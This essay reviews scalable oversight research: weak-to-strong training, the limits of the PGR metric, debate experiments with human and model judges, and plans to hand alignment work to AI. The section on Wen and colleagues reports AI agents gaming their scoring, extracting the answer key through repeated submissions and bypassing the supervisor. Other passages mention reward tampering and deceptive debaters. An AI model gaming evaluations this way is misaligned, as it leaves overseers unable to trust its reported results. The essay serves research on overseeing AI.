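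If poor results come from flawed proxies, such as a badly trained judge in 2024, they are weak evidence against the claims that oversight can work for AI at or somewhat above human level, or for AI of any capability. They still count against the most modest claim, that these methods improve the training of present models, because developers would train those models with judges much like the ones in the experiments. Anyone who argues that today's judges can't follow a debate is therefore admitting that debate doesn't yet help much. By the same reasoning, good results that depend on untypical judges or easy questions are also weak evidence about superhuman AI.

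### Good enough for a limited aim

The second answer accepts that these methods may stop working at some level of capability. In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever. The AXRP podcast episode *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) describes the team's plan to find out within four years how to build a trustworthy AI that could do alignment research at about human level, and to use it to solve the rest of the problem.

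In the forum discussion of the announcement, a reader asked about the future of scalable oversight and about obfuscated arguments, whose flaws neither debater can find. Leike's reply, collected in *All of janleike's Comments + Replies*, said he didn't understand why obfuscated arguments had changed so many people's minds. He thought there had never been good reason to believe that debate or decomposition would scale indefinitely, and he didn't expect obfuscated arguments to be a big obstacle for a while in some of the tasks he cared about most, namely alignment research. His best guess was that aligning roughly human-level research models would rely heavily on scalable oversight, which would provide very precise training signals, but would also require other methods, including interpretability (studying a model's internal workings) and adversarial testing.

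Christiano largely agreed. He thought debate and amplification were unlikely to scale indefinitely without major conceptual progress, in large part because of obfuscated arguments. But he saw little sign yet that such arguments were a practical problem for modestly superhuman systems.

*Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* already counted a more modest goal among Leike's reasons for optimism in December 2022, so the later experiments did not cause him to lower his aims. He was less fair to the earlier literature. In 2018, Irving and colleagues had offered their theorem about perfect players as a reason to expect unlimited scaling. The theorem may not have justified that expectation for real models, but it was why many people had found debate exciting.

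Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, draws the line in about the same place. He doubts that debate and amplification will scale to arbitrarily powerful models, and thinks researchers should focus on AI whose general abilities are around or somewhat above human level, even if it far surpasses people in narrower fields. Within that range, he is reasonably optimistic that the work will help. He is most interested in tests in which researchers assume that the AI is trying to subvert its overseers, in detecting reward hacking that people would miss, and in work that is hard to check, such as philosophy and strategy. Most existing experiments include none of these. An average score on multiple-choice questions might therefore be weak evidence for or against the work he values most.

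How good a reward signal needs to be depends on why it is wanted. In the forum exchange where he explained debate, Shah described the goal as a reward signal that the AI cannot hack, which he hoped would make both reward hacking and scheming less likely. Another participant preferred to consider the reasons separately. He thought bad rewards might turn a model into a schemer, but doubted that the effect was overwhelmingly strong. A model might also do something catastrophic because a flawed reward favoured it, but he expected earlier models to cause smaller accidents of the same kind first, so the catastrophe would not be very surprising. He thought the most important reason was that flawed rewards make a model less useful than it could have been.

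Shah was less sure that bad rewards contribute little to scheming, and thought their effect could be large. In 2024, he and his co-authors on the debate study had cited evidence that models that learn to flatter can go on to tamper with their own reward. He also argued that better training would let developers get the same competence from a smaller base model, which he thought would be less likely to scheme.

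Modest gains are worth having if better rewards matter mainly because they make AI more useful, and developers can weigh those gains against the cost of debate training much as they would for any other method. But if better rewards matter mainly because they prevent scheming, we can learn very little from a gain of a few points in accuracy. Researchers would need to compare how often models scheme after good and bad supervision, and the experiments that defenders and sceptics argue about didn't measure that.

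Google DeepMind has since narrowed the aim of some of its other alignment work. Shah and Farquhar wrote in 2026 that they used to favour conceptual approaches that might scale to superintelligence, and to avoid working on the current problems of Gemini, the company's main family of models. They now think current models are probably similar enough to those that will substantially speed up AI research for progress on current models to carry over. They also want to be ready in case near-future Gemini models drive that research themselves. Their oversight team still hopes its methods will help to align superhuman AI.

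A defender of scalable oversight who adopts the limited aim still claims that oversight improves the training of present models and that it can suffice for AI around human level, but no longer claims that it works however capable the AI becomes. A defender who also blames the proxies for today's weak results keeps only the claim about AI around human level, which nobody can yet test directly.

### Whether this only postpones the problem

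Sceptics reply that somebody will still have to supervise the systems that come after slightly superhuman AI. In *OpenAI launches superalignment taskforce*, Mowshowitz welcomed the company's commitment of a fifth of its computing power, but did not see how the plan made the hard parts of the problem easier rather than harder. *Why I don’t believe Superalignment will work* compares the plan to shovelling sand, which any large enough workforce can do, but warns that no amount of human-level labour will help if there is bedrock underneath. The post also expects most AI companies to use any period of cheap AI labour to build more capable systems. Joe Collman doubts that AI too weak to cause a catastrophe will speed up the most important alignment research more than tenfold, so he expects developers to remain under strong pressure to build something stronger.

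These objections are hardest to answer where people can't check the research. Leike agrees that people will eventually find it very hard to tell good AI-written alignment proposals from ones that only look good. He has written that "we're in pretty big trouble" if evaluating such proposals is no easier than producing them. He is less optimistic about philosophy than about technical work, because a persuasive manifesto is harder to refute than a false claim about data. Wei Dai, who has argued with him about this for years, thinks we are probably already in that trouble, because people are too easily convinced by informal arguments with hidden flaws.

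In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Joe Carlsmith agrees that conceptual work is harder to evaluate than experiments, but he suggests a partial way around this. AI systems that can be trusted with experiments could do a huge amount of testing on scalable oversight and on ways of detecting scheming before anyone has to rely on AI for the conceptual work.

Whether postponement is a fault depends on whether each generation of AI makes the next one easier to supervise. Suppose every handover to a more capable generation carries a 5 per cent risk of a serious unnoticed failure. Over ten handovers, the chance of at least one such failure is about 40 per cent. But if research in each generation halves the risk of the next handover, the total risk stays below 10 per cent however many handovers there are. Some evidence suggests that the risk will grow if methods don't improve. *Debate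 Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky et al., 2026) describes a 2025 study of oversight in four games, one of which was debate. Debate did best for a given difference in skill between overseer and overseen, but success rates fell in every game as the overseen system became stronger.

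## Weak-to-strong training: what a recovered performance gap shows

Weak-to-strong training has produced some of the most discouraging and some of the most encouraging results in scalable oversight research. In 2023, on the task closest to real alignment work, students typically recovered only about a tenth of the performance gap (a PGR of 0.1). In April 2026, a team of AI agents reached 0.97 on a similar task. A high PGR may owe more to the test than to the supervision, because PGR also depends on what the student knew beforehand, how good the ceiling is and how wide the gap is. The 0.97 result therefore doesn't by itself show that the problem is almost solved for models of that size.

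### The original experiments

Burns and colleagues ran the first experiments at OpenAI in 2023, with models from the GPT-4 family. Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text, took about ten million times as much computing power for the largest model as for the smallest. For each task, the researchers trained a small model on correct answers to half of the questions, then trained a larger model, the student, on the small model's answers to the other half.

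The language tasks came from 22 standard datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and the sentiment of a text, all converted into yes-or-no questions. The chess task was to find the best move in a puzzle. In reward modelling, the model had to predict which of two chatbot replies a person had preferred. Developers train chatbots on such predictions, so this task is the closest of the three to alignment work.

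Students nearly always beat their supervisors, but by very different amounts. On the language tasks, the performance gap recovered (PGR) was above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors and often above 0.5 for the largest students. In chess, it could exceed 0.4 when the supervisor was only a little weaker than the student, but it was close to zero with the weakest supervisors. In reward modelling, it was usually about 0.1 and almost never above 0.2. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF may scale poorly to superhuman models without new techniques.

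With the supervisor held fixed, PGR rose on the language tasks as the student got larger, but fell in chess. Sceptics expect the chess trend, in which supervision recovers less as the capability gap widens. Burns and colleagues tried bootstrapping, in which the small model labelled puzzles for a slightly larger one, which labelled puzzles for a larger one still, and so on up to the largest. This partly corrected the decline in chess, but it helped only a little on the language tasks and not at all on reward modelling.

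The biggest improvement came from changing what the student learns to match. In plain training, the target for each question is the supervisor's label, given as a probability. Burns and colleagues added what they call an auxiliary confidence loss, which mixes that label with the student's own current answer, rounded to a firm yes (1) or no (0):

target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × student's rounded answer

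The weight α starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students. If the supervisor gives a statement a 30 per cent chance of being true and the student gives it 80 per cent, the student's answer rounds to 1. With α at 0.75, the target is then 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or about 0.83. Plain training would have pulled the student down towards 0.3, but the mixture leaves it near 0.8, so a confident student can keep its answer when the label disagrees.

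Reinforcing the student's own answers during training raised the median performance gap recovered (PGR) on the language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 with the weakest supervisor and the largest student. It did slightly worse than plain training for smaller students, which makes sense because reinforcing a student's answers helps only if they are mostly right.

Burns and colleagues named two ways their set-up could make the results look too good. One is that future models will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, so a superhuman student might learn to reproduce human errors. The students in the experiments had never trained to predict small models and were rather bad at it. Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did, but copying still hurt performance. On the language tasks, stopping each training run when the student was most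 accurate, which is possible only with the correct answers, would have raised the performance gap recovered (PGR) by about 0.15.

The other worry is leakage from pretraining. The models' pretraining text probably included questions much like the test questions, along with their answers. The abilities that matter most in a superhuman model may never have appeared in human text, which could make them harder to draw out. To check whether the effect depends on leakage, Burns and colleagues had AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, label photographs for newer image models that had learned without labels. PGR was still 0.58 for a smaller student and 0.42 for a larger one. Leakage therefore can't fully explain the effect, but this test doesn't address the worry about imitation.

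### What the student already knew

Results from few-shot prompting strengthen the leakage objection on the language tasks. Burns and colleagues tried this method, which puts a few solved examples before the question instead of training the model, on seven of the tasks with five examples each. For the largest models, prompting with correct examples worked about as well on many tasks as full training on correct labels. When the examples used the weak supervisor's labels, prompting the largest students still matched or beat plain weak-to-strong training, though training with the confidence loss generally did better than prompting.

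If five examples recover much of the gap, thousands of weak labels may have taught the student little beyond which question to answer. That would be consistent with the aim of Burns and colleagues, who wanted the labels to draw out knowledge rather than supply it, but a high PGR would then mostly show that the student's knowledge was easy to draw out. Supervising a superhuman AI this way would require its knowledge of whether its own code is safe to be just as easy to draw out, and the language tasks provide little evidence about that.

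The chess results show a related weakness in PGR. Some large students did worse after training on a much weaker model's labels than they did with no training. PGR doesn't reflect this because it measures improvement over the supervisor's score, not the untrained student's. Suppose the supervisor solves 20 per cent of puzzles, the untrained student 50, the trained student 45 and the ceiling is 80. The PGR is 25/60, or about 0.42, a seemingly good result even though training made the student worse. Anyone reporting a PGR should also report the untrained student's score.

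More recent work supports the view that PGR largely reflects prior knowledge. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) took several hundred saved copies of two models, each with about seven billion parameters, from different points in pretraining. They trained each copy on preference labels from a smaller, one-billion-parameter model. Copies from early in pretraining failed to beat this supervisor, but later ones did, by a margin that grew and then levelled off.

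Yao and colleagues also measured how easily a linear classifier could read the right answer from each copy's internal activity before it was trained on any weak labels. On one dataset, this measure predicted about 90 per cent of the variation in how well students from one model family later performed. The design partly guarantees this result, because the researchers froze each model and trained only a small layer on top, so the student could use only what the model had learned in pretraining. Still, the experiment suggests that weak-to-strong gains don't depend on the labels alone.

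### A replication in which most improvements failed

EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, repeated the language experiments with a Qwen model of 0.5 billion parameters as supervisor and a Llama model of 8 billion as student. Four of its 25 datasets were too easy to be informative, because every model got almost everything right. The performance gap recovered (PGR) was above zero on all of the other 21. The basic effect is therefore reliable, at least on questions of this kind.

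Improving on basic weak-to-strong training proved much harder. EleutherAI had the student relabel its own training data, then trained a fresh copy on the new labels. Doing this twice brought no consistent gain. The group also used simple classifiers on the student's internal activity to find suspicious labels. Dropping or replacing those labels mostly did worse than leaving them alone. Two other changes to the training target did no better.

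Only the confidence loss showed promise. It beat plain training on 16 of the 21 datasets, and at least that many wins would occur by chance about one time in 75. But two statistical tests that account for the size of the differences were not significant (p = 0.135 and p = 0.079), so the typical benefit was small or uncertain. EleutherAI points out that Burns and colleagues also saw little benefit at about this model size, so this doesn't contradict the 2023 result.

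EleutherAI suggests that plain training may already draw out nearly everything the student knows about these tasks. Its more important lesson for scalable oversight is that results varied too much between datasets for anyone to assume a method would work on a new one. Developers supervising a superhuman model would therefore need a set of questions with answers more reliable than unaided people can give, and they would probably need debate, decomposition or some other way of helping the supervisor to get them. Weak-to-strong training could then extend good supervision further, but developers would still need those answers to check whether it had worked.

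### Passing the ceiling, and gaps that are too small

PGR can exceed 1 because the ceiling is not necessarily the best the student can do. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, reported such values on mathematics. They had a small model attempt each problem ten times, with its reasoning written out, and kept only the problems on which its answers mostly agreed. They then trained a much larger model on those solutions. This filter removed many of the hard problems, so they had the trained model attempt the discarded ones and added its consistent answers to the training data for a second round. The highest PGR after two rounds was 1.27, and a third round raised it to 1.34.

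The ceiling is the score that one way of training on correct answers produces, and a better way of training can beat it. A student passing the ceiling is therefore not evidence that wrong answers teach better than right ones. Likewise, a PGR near 1 means only that the student came close to that particular ceiling, which may itself be low. The written reasoning probably mattered, because when Shi and colleagues trained students on bare answers, the students did worse than their supervisors. The small models were also finished chatbots, already trained to lay out a solution, so their labels passed on some of that training. The result is therefore partly about what makes good training data for mathematics.

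Some of the excess was probably luck. On one 500-problem test, the supervisor solved 57 problems, the ceiling model 98 and the best student from the second round 109. The gap between the supervisor and the ceiling model was 41 problems, so each extra problem the student solved added more than 0.02 to its PGR. Shi and colleagues had also tried several versions of their method and highlighted the one that did best on this test. On a larger test of 5,000 problems, the same student's PGR fell from 1.27 to 1.07, and another's fell from 1.20 to 0.99.

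Narrow gaps make this much worse. Suppose the supervisor scores 60 per cent, the ceiling 62 and the student 61, for a PGR of 0.5. If the student's measured score is off by one point, PGR becomes 0 or 1. If the error is in the ceiling instead, PGR is 1 when the ceiling comes out at 61 and 0.33 when it comes out at 63. With a supervisor at 60, a student at 75 and a ceiling at 90, a one-point error in the student's score only moves PGR between 0.47 and 0.53. In general, an error in the student's score changes PGR by

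error / (ceiling − weak)

An error of one percentage point is not unusual. At 60 per cent accuracy, a test with about 2,400 questions has a standard error of one point, and many tests have fewer questions.

The scores behind a few published figures show how little PGR reveals about the size of a gain:

| Experiment | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | Points gained | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
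| Burns and colleagues, images, smaller student | 56.6 | 60.7 | 63.7 | 4.1 | 0.58 |
| Burns and colleagues, images, larger student | 56.6 | 64.2 | 74.9 | 7.6 | 0.42 |
| Shi and colleagues, school mathematics | 74.8 | 81.5 | 80.4 | 6.7 | 1.21 |
| Shi and colleagues, harder mathematics, 500 problems | 11.4 | 21.8 | 19.6 | 10.4 | 1.27 |
| Shi and colleagues, harder mathematics, 5,000 problems | 9.3 | 20.9 | 20.1 | 11.6 | 1.07 |

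The larger image model gained almost twice as many points as the smaller one, but its performance gap recovered (PGR) is lower because it had a larger gap to close. Ranking the two by PGR alone would favour the less accurate classifier. Comparisons across studies are even less reliable, and the 45 per cent that Kenton and colleagues report for debate training is measured between different endpoints.

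### Nine agents and one number

The most striking PGR so far comes from a study in which Wen and colleagues gave the problem to AI agents. The supervisor was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was a newer Qwen model with 4 billion. The main task was to decide which of two chat replies was better, which is similar to the reward modelling on which the 2023 students did so badly. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and got a best PGR of 0.23.

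Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the task for five days, sharing findings and code. Each started from a different, deliberately vague direction. After 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000, they had recovered 0.97 of the performance gap. The comparison with the humans is uneven, since the humans tuned existing methods while the agents could invent new ones and had far more hours. But the result undercuts the idea that low scores on such tasks reflect a hard limit, because nearly all of the missing performance was recoverable. EleutherAI's suggestion that plain training already recovers nearly everything it is possible to recover doesn't hold on this task.

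The agents' methods mostly used the weak labels as one clue among several. One method, with a PGR of 0.93, searched the student's internal activity for a pattern that separated better replies from worse ones, and gave more weight to labels that agreed with that pattern. It then adjusted the student so that swapping the order of the two replies did not change its choice. Another, with a PGR of 0.78, prompted the untrained student to choose between the replies under several wordings, used its choices to estimate where the supervisor was likely to be wrong, and trained on corrected labels. Like the confidence loss, these methods rely more on the student's own judgments, so they succeed when those judgments are good.

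The agents also found ways to raise the score that had nothing to do with supervision. On the mathematics task, where the model had to judge whether a solution was right, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct and ignored the supervisor. On the coding task, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Others extracted the answer key from the scoring system by changing their answer to a single question, resubmitting, and checking whether PGR went up. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. Limiting submissions stopped them only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours of work.

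Anthropic reports that the team detected and disqualified these entries, so they don't account for the 0.97. But disqualifying them doesn't correct for the effect of repeated submissions. The agents could submit as often as they liked, and some tried many random starting points and kept the one that happened to score best. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the test set had in effect become part of the search. A method chosen from hundreds of attempts on the same questions will partly fit those questions. Separate test questions of a different kind gave only limited protection, because some of the shortcuts in mathematics and coding worked on those as well.

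Testing the methods on new tasks is a better check. Wen and colleagues applied two methods that the agents had found on chat preferences to mathematics and coding, adjusting settings but not the methods themselves. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which was still double the human baseline. The second reached 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on coding. They attribute this failure to the method's heavy reliance on the student's guesses before training, which were much worse for code than for mathematics.

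### The method that did not carry over to Claude Sonnet 4

The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and a dataset of preferences about helpfulness. The best configuration gained 0.5 points, which was too small to distinguish from noise.

The researchers tried only one method on Sonnet 4, and Anthropic's two accounts differ on which it was. The company's summary calls it the agents' most effective method. The technical post by Wen and colleagues calls it one of the top ideas and identifies it as the label-correcting method, which had a PGR of 0.78, well below the method at 0.93 and the record of 0.97. The technical post is probably right, because it is more specific and was written by the people who did the work. If so, the null result is not direct evidence about the method that had worked on both mathematics and coding.

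Wen and colleagues attribute this to the method's input: the method needs clear preferences from the student to correct the supervisor's labels, and Sonnet 4's preferences between the two replies were too weak to correct much. They suspect that their prompt was at fault. It had the model choose A or B in a single word, and they did not try letting it reason first. The second method failed on coding because of the same weakness in its input, as the student's unaided guesses were poor.

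This explanation is reasonable and would be easy to test. If it is right, letting the model reason before it chooses should make its preferences clearer, and the gain should appear. Until someone runs that experiment, the explanation rests on one failed attempt with one method. Wen and colleagues warn that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data the agents worked with.

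### A weaker model repairs a stronger one

In August 2026, Anthropic published a result that looks like the success missing in April. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) mostly used Claude Opus 4.8 to fix faults such as deception and flattery in small open models. But in one experiment they had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable than Sonnet 5 and had not yet been through most of its alignment training.

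In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 went through more than 50 rounds of writing training data and checking how the retrained model scored. The scores came from Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI puts the model in awkward situations and another grades its behaviour. The best-scoring dataset had only about 2,400 examples. According to Anthropic, training on it closed 65 per cent of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72 per cent for the released Opus 4.8 after full alignment training.

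The percentages look like PGR but measure something else. In weak-to-strong training, the student learns only from the weak model's labels, and the experiment tests whether it can become more accurate than those labels. Sonnet 5 was acting as a researcher. If it wrote bad training data, Petri gave the result a bad score and Sonnet 5 could try something different. Sonnet 5's skill at designing data and Petri's ability to detect bad behaviour limited the outcome, and Sonnet 5 never had to be right about questions it couldn't answer. The upper endpoint was also a perfect score rather than the performance of a model trained on correct labels.

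The two models were also close in general capability, scoring 156 and 158 on one index. Chen and colleagues chose these faults because tests for them already exist, and contrast them with problems such as scalable oversight, where success is hard to measure. They did not check whether the improvement lasts through further reinforcement learning.

The study is more relevant to the plan to hand alignment research over to AI than to weak supervision. It suggests that a model can do useful repair work on a somewhat stronger successor when a good test of the fault exists. The hard part is then making the test reliable. Petri relies on AI graders, which might miss some bad behavior by a much more capable model. Grading that model would again require a weaker system to supervise a stronger one.

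### What low, high and non-transferring scores imply

A low PGR, like the 0.1 on reward modelling in 2023, counts against the hope that strong models will correct their supervisors' mistakes on their own. It counts less against the rest of the agenda, and is arguably a reason to pursue it. Debate and decomposition are attempts to improve the labels themselves, which would be much less necessary if strong students reliably corrected bad ones. Burns and colleagues describe their approach as a complement to such methods. A low score would be more worrying if it persisted after a serious search for better weak-to-strong methods. It did not persist for small models judging chat replies, where the agents reached a PGR of 0.97.

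A high PGR shows that the student had the ability and that some method could bring it out. It supports the modest claim that weak labels can usefully train present models, provided the student also beats its own untrained score. It is weaker evidence that people could supervise an AI more capable than themselves, because the agents needed PGR scores to find their method, and those scores came from comparing the student's answers with correct ones. People supervising such an AI would not have those scores. They would have to choose a method using questions they can check, then trust it on questions they can't. The best method's 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding are therefore more informative than the 0.97.

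Even a PGR of 1 would not show what happens when another model is trained against the resulting model. A reward model can judge nearly all ordinary replies correctly and still misjudge a few unusual kinds, which a model trained against it would learn to exploit. Burns and colleagues listed this as something to test. They also proposed having children of about eight or nine supervise the strongest models, to see whether human errors resemble those of small models. Either experiment would tell us more about how PGR relates to people supervising models stronger than themselves than a higher PGR on the same kind of dataset would.

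How much a method's failure to transfer damages the research agenda depends on whether the failure was predictable. The Sonnet 4 result is weak evidence against weak-to-strong training in general, since it involved one method and one crude way of asking for the model's preferences. It is much stronger evidence against expecting a PGR from small models to hold for large ones. If such failures are unpredictable, developers without an answer key could deploy a method that has stopped working and not notice. Wen and colleagues' explanation is more hopeful, because developers can measure how clear a model's preferences are without knowing the right answers. Faint preferences would be a reason not to use the method, but clear ones would offer only limited reassurance, since a model can be confident and wrong, and only questions with trustworthy answers would reveal the error.

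## Debate as an aid to a judge: when it helps and when it does not

Weak-to-strong training takes the supervisor's labels as they come. Debate is supposed to make the labels better, and the simplest test of that trains nobody. Two debaters argue, a judge picks an answer, and researchers count how often the judge is right. (Training the debaters on those verdicts brings problems of its own.)

Experiments on whether debate helps a judge seem to contradict each other. In one experiment, people got 60 per cent of questions right without help and 88 per cent after a debate. In another, people who read arguments for both sides did slightly worse than people who read none. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in whether the judges could see the evidence and what the researchers compared debate with.

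### Two experiments that found nothing

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) used questions about science-fiction stories of around 5,000 words. The questions came from QuALITY, a dataset that several later debate experiments also used. Fourteen experienced writers read the stories. For each question, one writer argued for the right answer and another for a tempting wrong one, each using up to three quotations as support. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer.

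The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds per question with the whole story on the screen. On some questions they saw only the story, on others they also saw the quotations, and on the rest they saw the arguments as well. With the story alone they got between 63 and 70 per cent right, depending on how the researchers had picked the wrong option. Quotations raised this to between 72 and 74 per cent. Adding arguments did not improve on this, with scores between 68 and 72 per cent. In a survey afterwards, nearly a quarter of the workers said they had come to distrust the arguments and ignored them.

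Debate may have failed to help judges in the earlier experiment because the two writers never answered each other, so nobody pointed out the flaws in the false argument. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* by hiring writers to attack the existing arguments. They also picked the best 16 of 32 judges and gave them five minutes per judgment instead of 90 seconds. Judges who saw only the story and quotations got 74.8 per cent right. Judges who also read the arguments got 72.8 per cent right, and 72.2 per cent after reading the counter-arguments. These differences were not statistically significant. The arguments still made no difference when the researchers gave judges a larger reward for abstaining if unsure.

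With only sixteen judges, the study could have missed a small benefit. Both experiments were also hard tests for debate. The judges could look at the story themselves, and the comparison group had the same quotations, so the arguments could add only interpretation.

### Taking the text away

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) kept the stories but hid them from the judge. The participants were 19 people at New York University, 12 of them from its debating team. Two debaters who had read the story defended opposite answers, and the judge saw only their arguments and the short passages they quoted, which the software verified. After each round the judge gave a probability for each answer and could either stop or accept a small penalty to continue. Because the stories were fiction, judges nearly always started with probabilities close to 50 per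 cent.

The researchers compared debate with assigned consultancy, and doubled the consultant's word limits so that the judge could get as much text per round as in a debate. Judges were right in 84 per cent of debates and 74 per cent of consultancies (p = 0.04). The researchers estimated that the highest achievable score was about 92.5 per cent, because some questions were ambiguous or had faulty answers. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 for consultancies.

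Debate helped partly because an opponent could quote evidence that a dishonest consultant would keep from the judge. Consultants who defended a false answer fooled the judge 40 per cent of the time, and in about half of all consultancy errors, the judge had failed to get the decisive passage out of a dishonest consultant. Consultants revealed more of the story than debaters did (5.8 per cent against 3.5), yet their judges did worse, which partly answers the objection that debate with a hidden text only restores information the experimenters withheld.

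Debate had no such advantage when GPT-4 argued in place of humans. Judges were right in 78 per cent of its debates and 80 per cent of its consultancies. GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges, who did better when it defended the wrong answer as a consultant (87 per cent) than when it defended the right one (74 per cent). If a lone consultant can't deceive the judge, an opponent has little to expose. The timing also weakens the comparison, because the researchers began the consultancies months after the debates and the mix of participants changed in between.

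*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported much better results from AI debaters on the same kind of question. For each speech, GPT-4-Turbo wrote sixteen versions and a model chose the most persuasive. Human judges got 60 per cent right with no arguments, 78 per cent with assigned consultancy and 88 per cent with debate. The debate figure is about what people get when they can read the story. Model judges got 48, 54 and 76 per cent in the same three conditions. They became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as the consultants did. This contrast is some of the best evidence that lying is harder than refuting a lie, at least on these questions.

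Khan and colleagues also varied what the debaters could write. Model judges were less accurate when debaters could argue but not quote, and more accurate when they could quote but not argue, than when they could do both. As in the first experiment by Parrish and colleagues, the quotations helped the judges, rather than the arguments. Debate contributed by having two opposed people, or models, choose which passages to quote. Khan and colleagues limit their conclusion to debates with verified evidence, because without it the dishonest debater could make up a different story and the judge could not tell.

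### When the judge sees what the debaters see

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested debate on nine tasks. Only three of them gave the debaters a text that the judge could not see. The others covered mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge, and included one set of questions with images. Gemini 1.5 Pro debated, and four models of different strengths judged.

On the hidden-text tasks, three of the four judges did better with debate than with no help. Even so, every judge did better still when it simply read the text. On the written tasks with nothing hidden, the results against the direct-answer baseline were:

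| Judge | Debate against answering directly, nothing hidden |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (weakest) | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (same model as the debaters) | Worse |

The researchers think the two middle judges are the most informative. Gemma 7B was probably too weak to follow a debate, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was no weaker than the debaters. For the two middle judges, one gain from debate only just reached significance and the other did not. On the image questions, debate made no significant difference.

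Debate beat assigned consultancy on every kind of task, which makes it look like a consistent success, but the same debates barely seem to work when compared with the direct-answer baseline.

### Why the baseline decides the verdict

A judge's accuracy with a single consultant is

accuracy = q × r + (1 − q) × w

where q is the share of questions on which the consultant argues for the right answer, r is how often the judge is right when it does, and w is how often she is right when it argues for the wrong one. Assigned consultancy fixes q at one half by forcing the consultant into false advocacy. In open consultancy, q is however often the consultant picks the right answer.

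Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Each judged claims such as whether home-made cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical masks. GPT-4o argued using reference sources that the judges did not have. Judges gave an answer, went through three rounds of debate or assigned consultancy, and answered again. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent, while consultancy left it nearly unchanged (61.4 to 60.0 per cent).

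The published figures imply that judges were right 84 per cent of the time when the consultant defended the truth and only 37 per cent when it defended a falsehood. If GPT-4o had instead chosen its own side and been right on 85 per cent of the claims, judges who reacted in the same way would have scored 0.85 × 84 + 0.15 × 37, or about 77 per cent, well above debate. The consultant would have needed to be right only about 70 per cent of the time to match debate.

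The real figure would probably be somewhat lower, because a consultant tends to go wrong on hard questions, where judges also struggle. Kenton and colleagues saw this in their data and also found that open consultancy did better on average than debate on the hidden-text tasks, where debate had looked strongest. On the other tasks, the best judge did about equally well with either method, and weaker judges did better with consultancy. Debate kept its advantage only on questions where the AI had chosen the wrong answer.

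Neither baseline is right for every question. Open consultancy is more informative about whether debate would improve on current practice. If the concern is deception, the relevant measure is the judge's accuracy when the AI defends a wrong answer, whether it chose that answer or was assigned it.

In double consultancy, a baseline between consultancy and debate, the judge hears a consultant for each answer but the two never respond to each other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) tested trained debaters against both forms of consultancy. On easy questions, judge accuracy was 82.5 per cent with debate, 82.2 with double consultancy and 73.5 with single consultancy. On hard questions, debate led double consultancy by nearly four points and single consultancy by nine. Most of debate's advantage over single consultancy therefore came from the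 judge hearing both sides rather than from the exchange between them.

The baseline also explains a surprising headline result from Rahman and colleagues, who report that debate's advantage over consultancy was 15 points for judges with mainstream views and under 5 for sceptics, where it wasn't significant. Debate raised both groups' accuracy by about 7 points, so the result doesn't show that debate mainly helps people who already trust the science. The difference came from consultancy, which lowered the mainstream group's accuracy by more than 7 points and raised the sceptics' by 5. When a consultant argued against a correct first answer, mainstream judges kept it only 40 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for sceptics.

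### People who know that the model is usually right

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested human judges in a set-up close to open consultancy. Each of 192 people answered four questions on medicine, two areas of law, and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They gave a first guess and then questioned a language model as much as they liked. The researchers told them the model was usually but not always correct, and chose the questions so that its answer was right on three of the four. Half the participants first read model-written arguments for both possible answers.

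Participants who saw the two arguments finished with 73 per cent correct, compared with 69 per cent for those who did not. The planned tests showed no significant benefit from the arguments. Agreeing with the model every time would have scored 75 per cent, more than either group averaged after questioning it.

Participants who had read both arguments did better on the questions that the model got wrong, with no obvious loss on those it got right. The researchers had not planned this comparison, but the improvement matches what Kenton and colleagues found with model judges. A four-point difference is about as large as the margin of error on either group's score, so the study is decent evidence against a large gain but weak evidence for or against a small one. It also isn't a test of full debate, since neither argument was written in response to the other.

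Recchia and colleagues also reexamined the 2022 sandwiching experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people with a model's help had outperformed both the model and unaided people. On the factual questions, participants who talked to the model for more than one turn were less likely to be right. Part of the success may therefore have come from participants answering when they knew the answer and otherwise believing the model. That works while people know things that models don't, so it will stop working as models catch up. In a second study, people had about 20 minutes to check the model's answer online. A list of suggested research questions did not help them overall.

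### Elasky and colleagues: a critic and a visible answer

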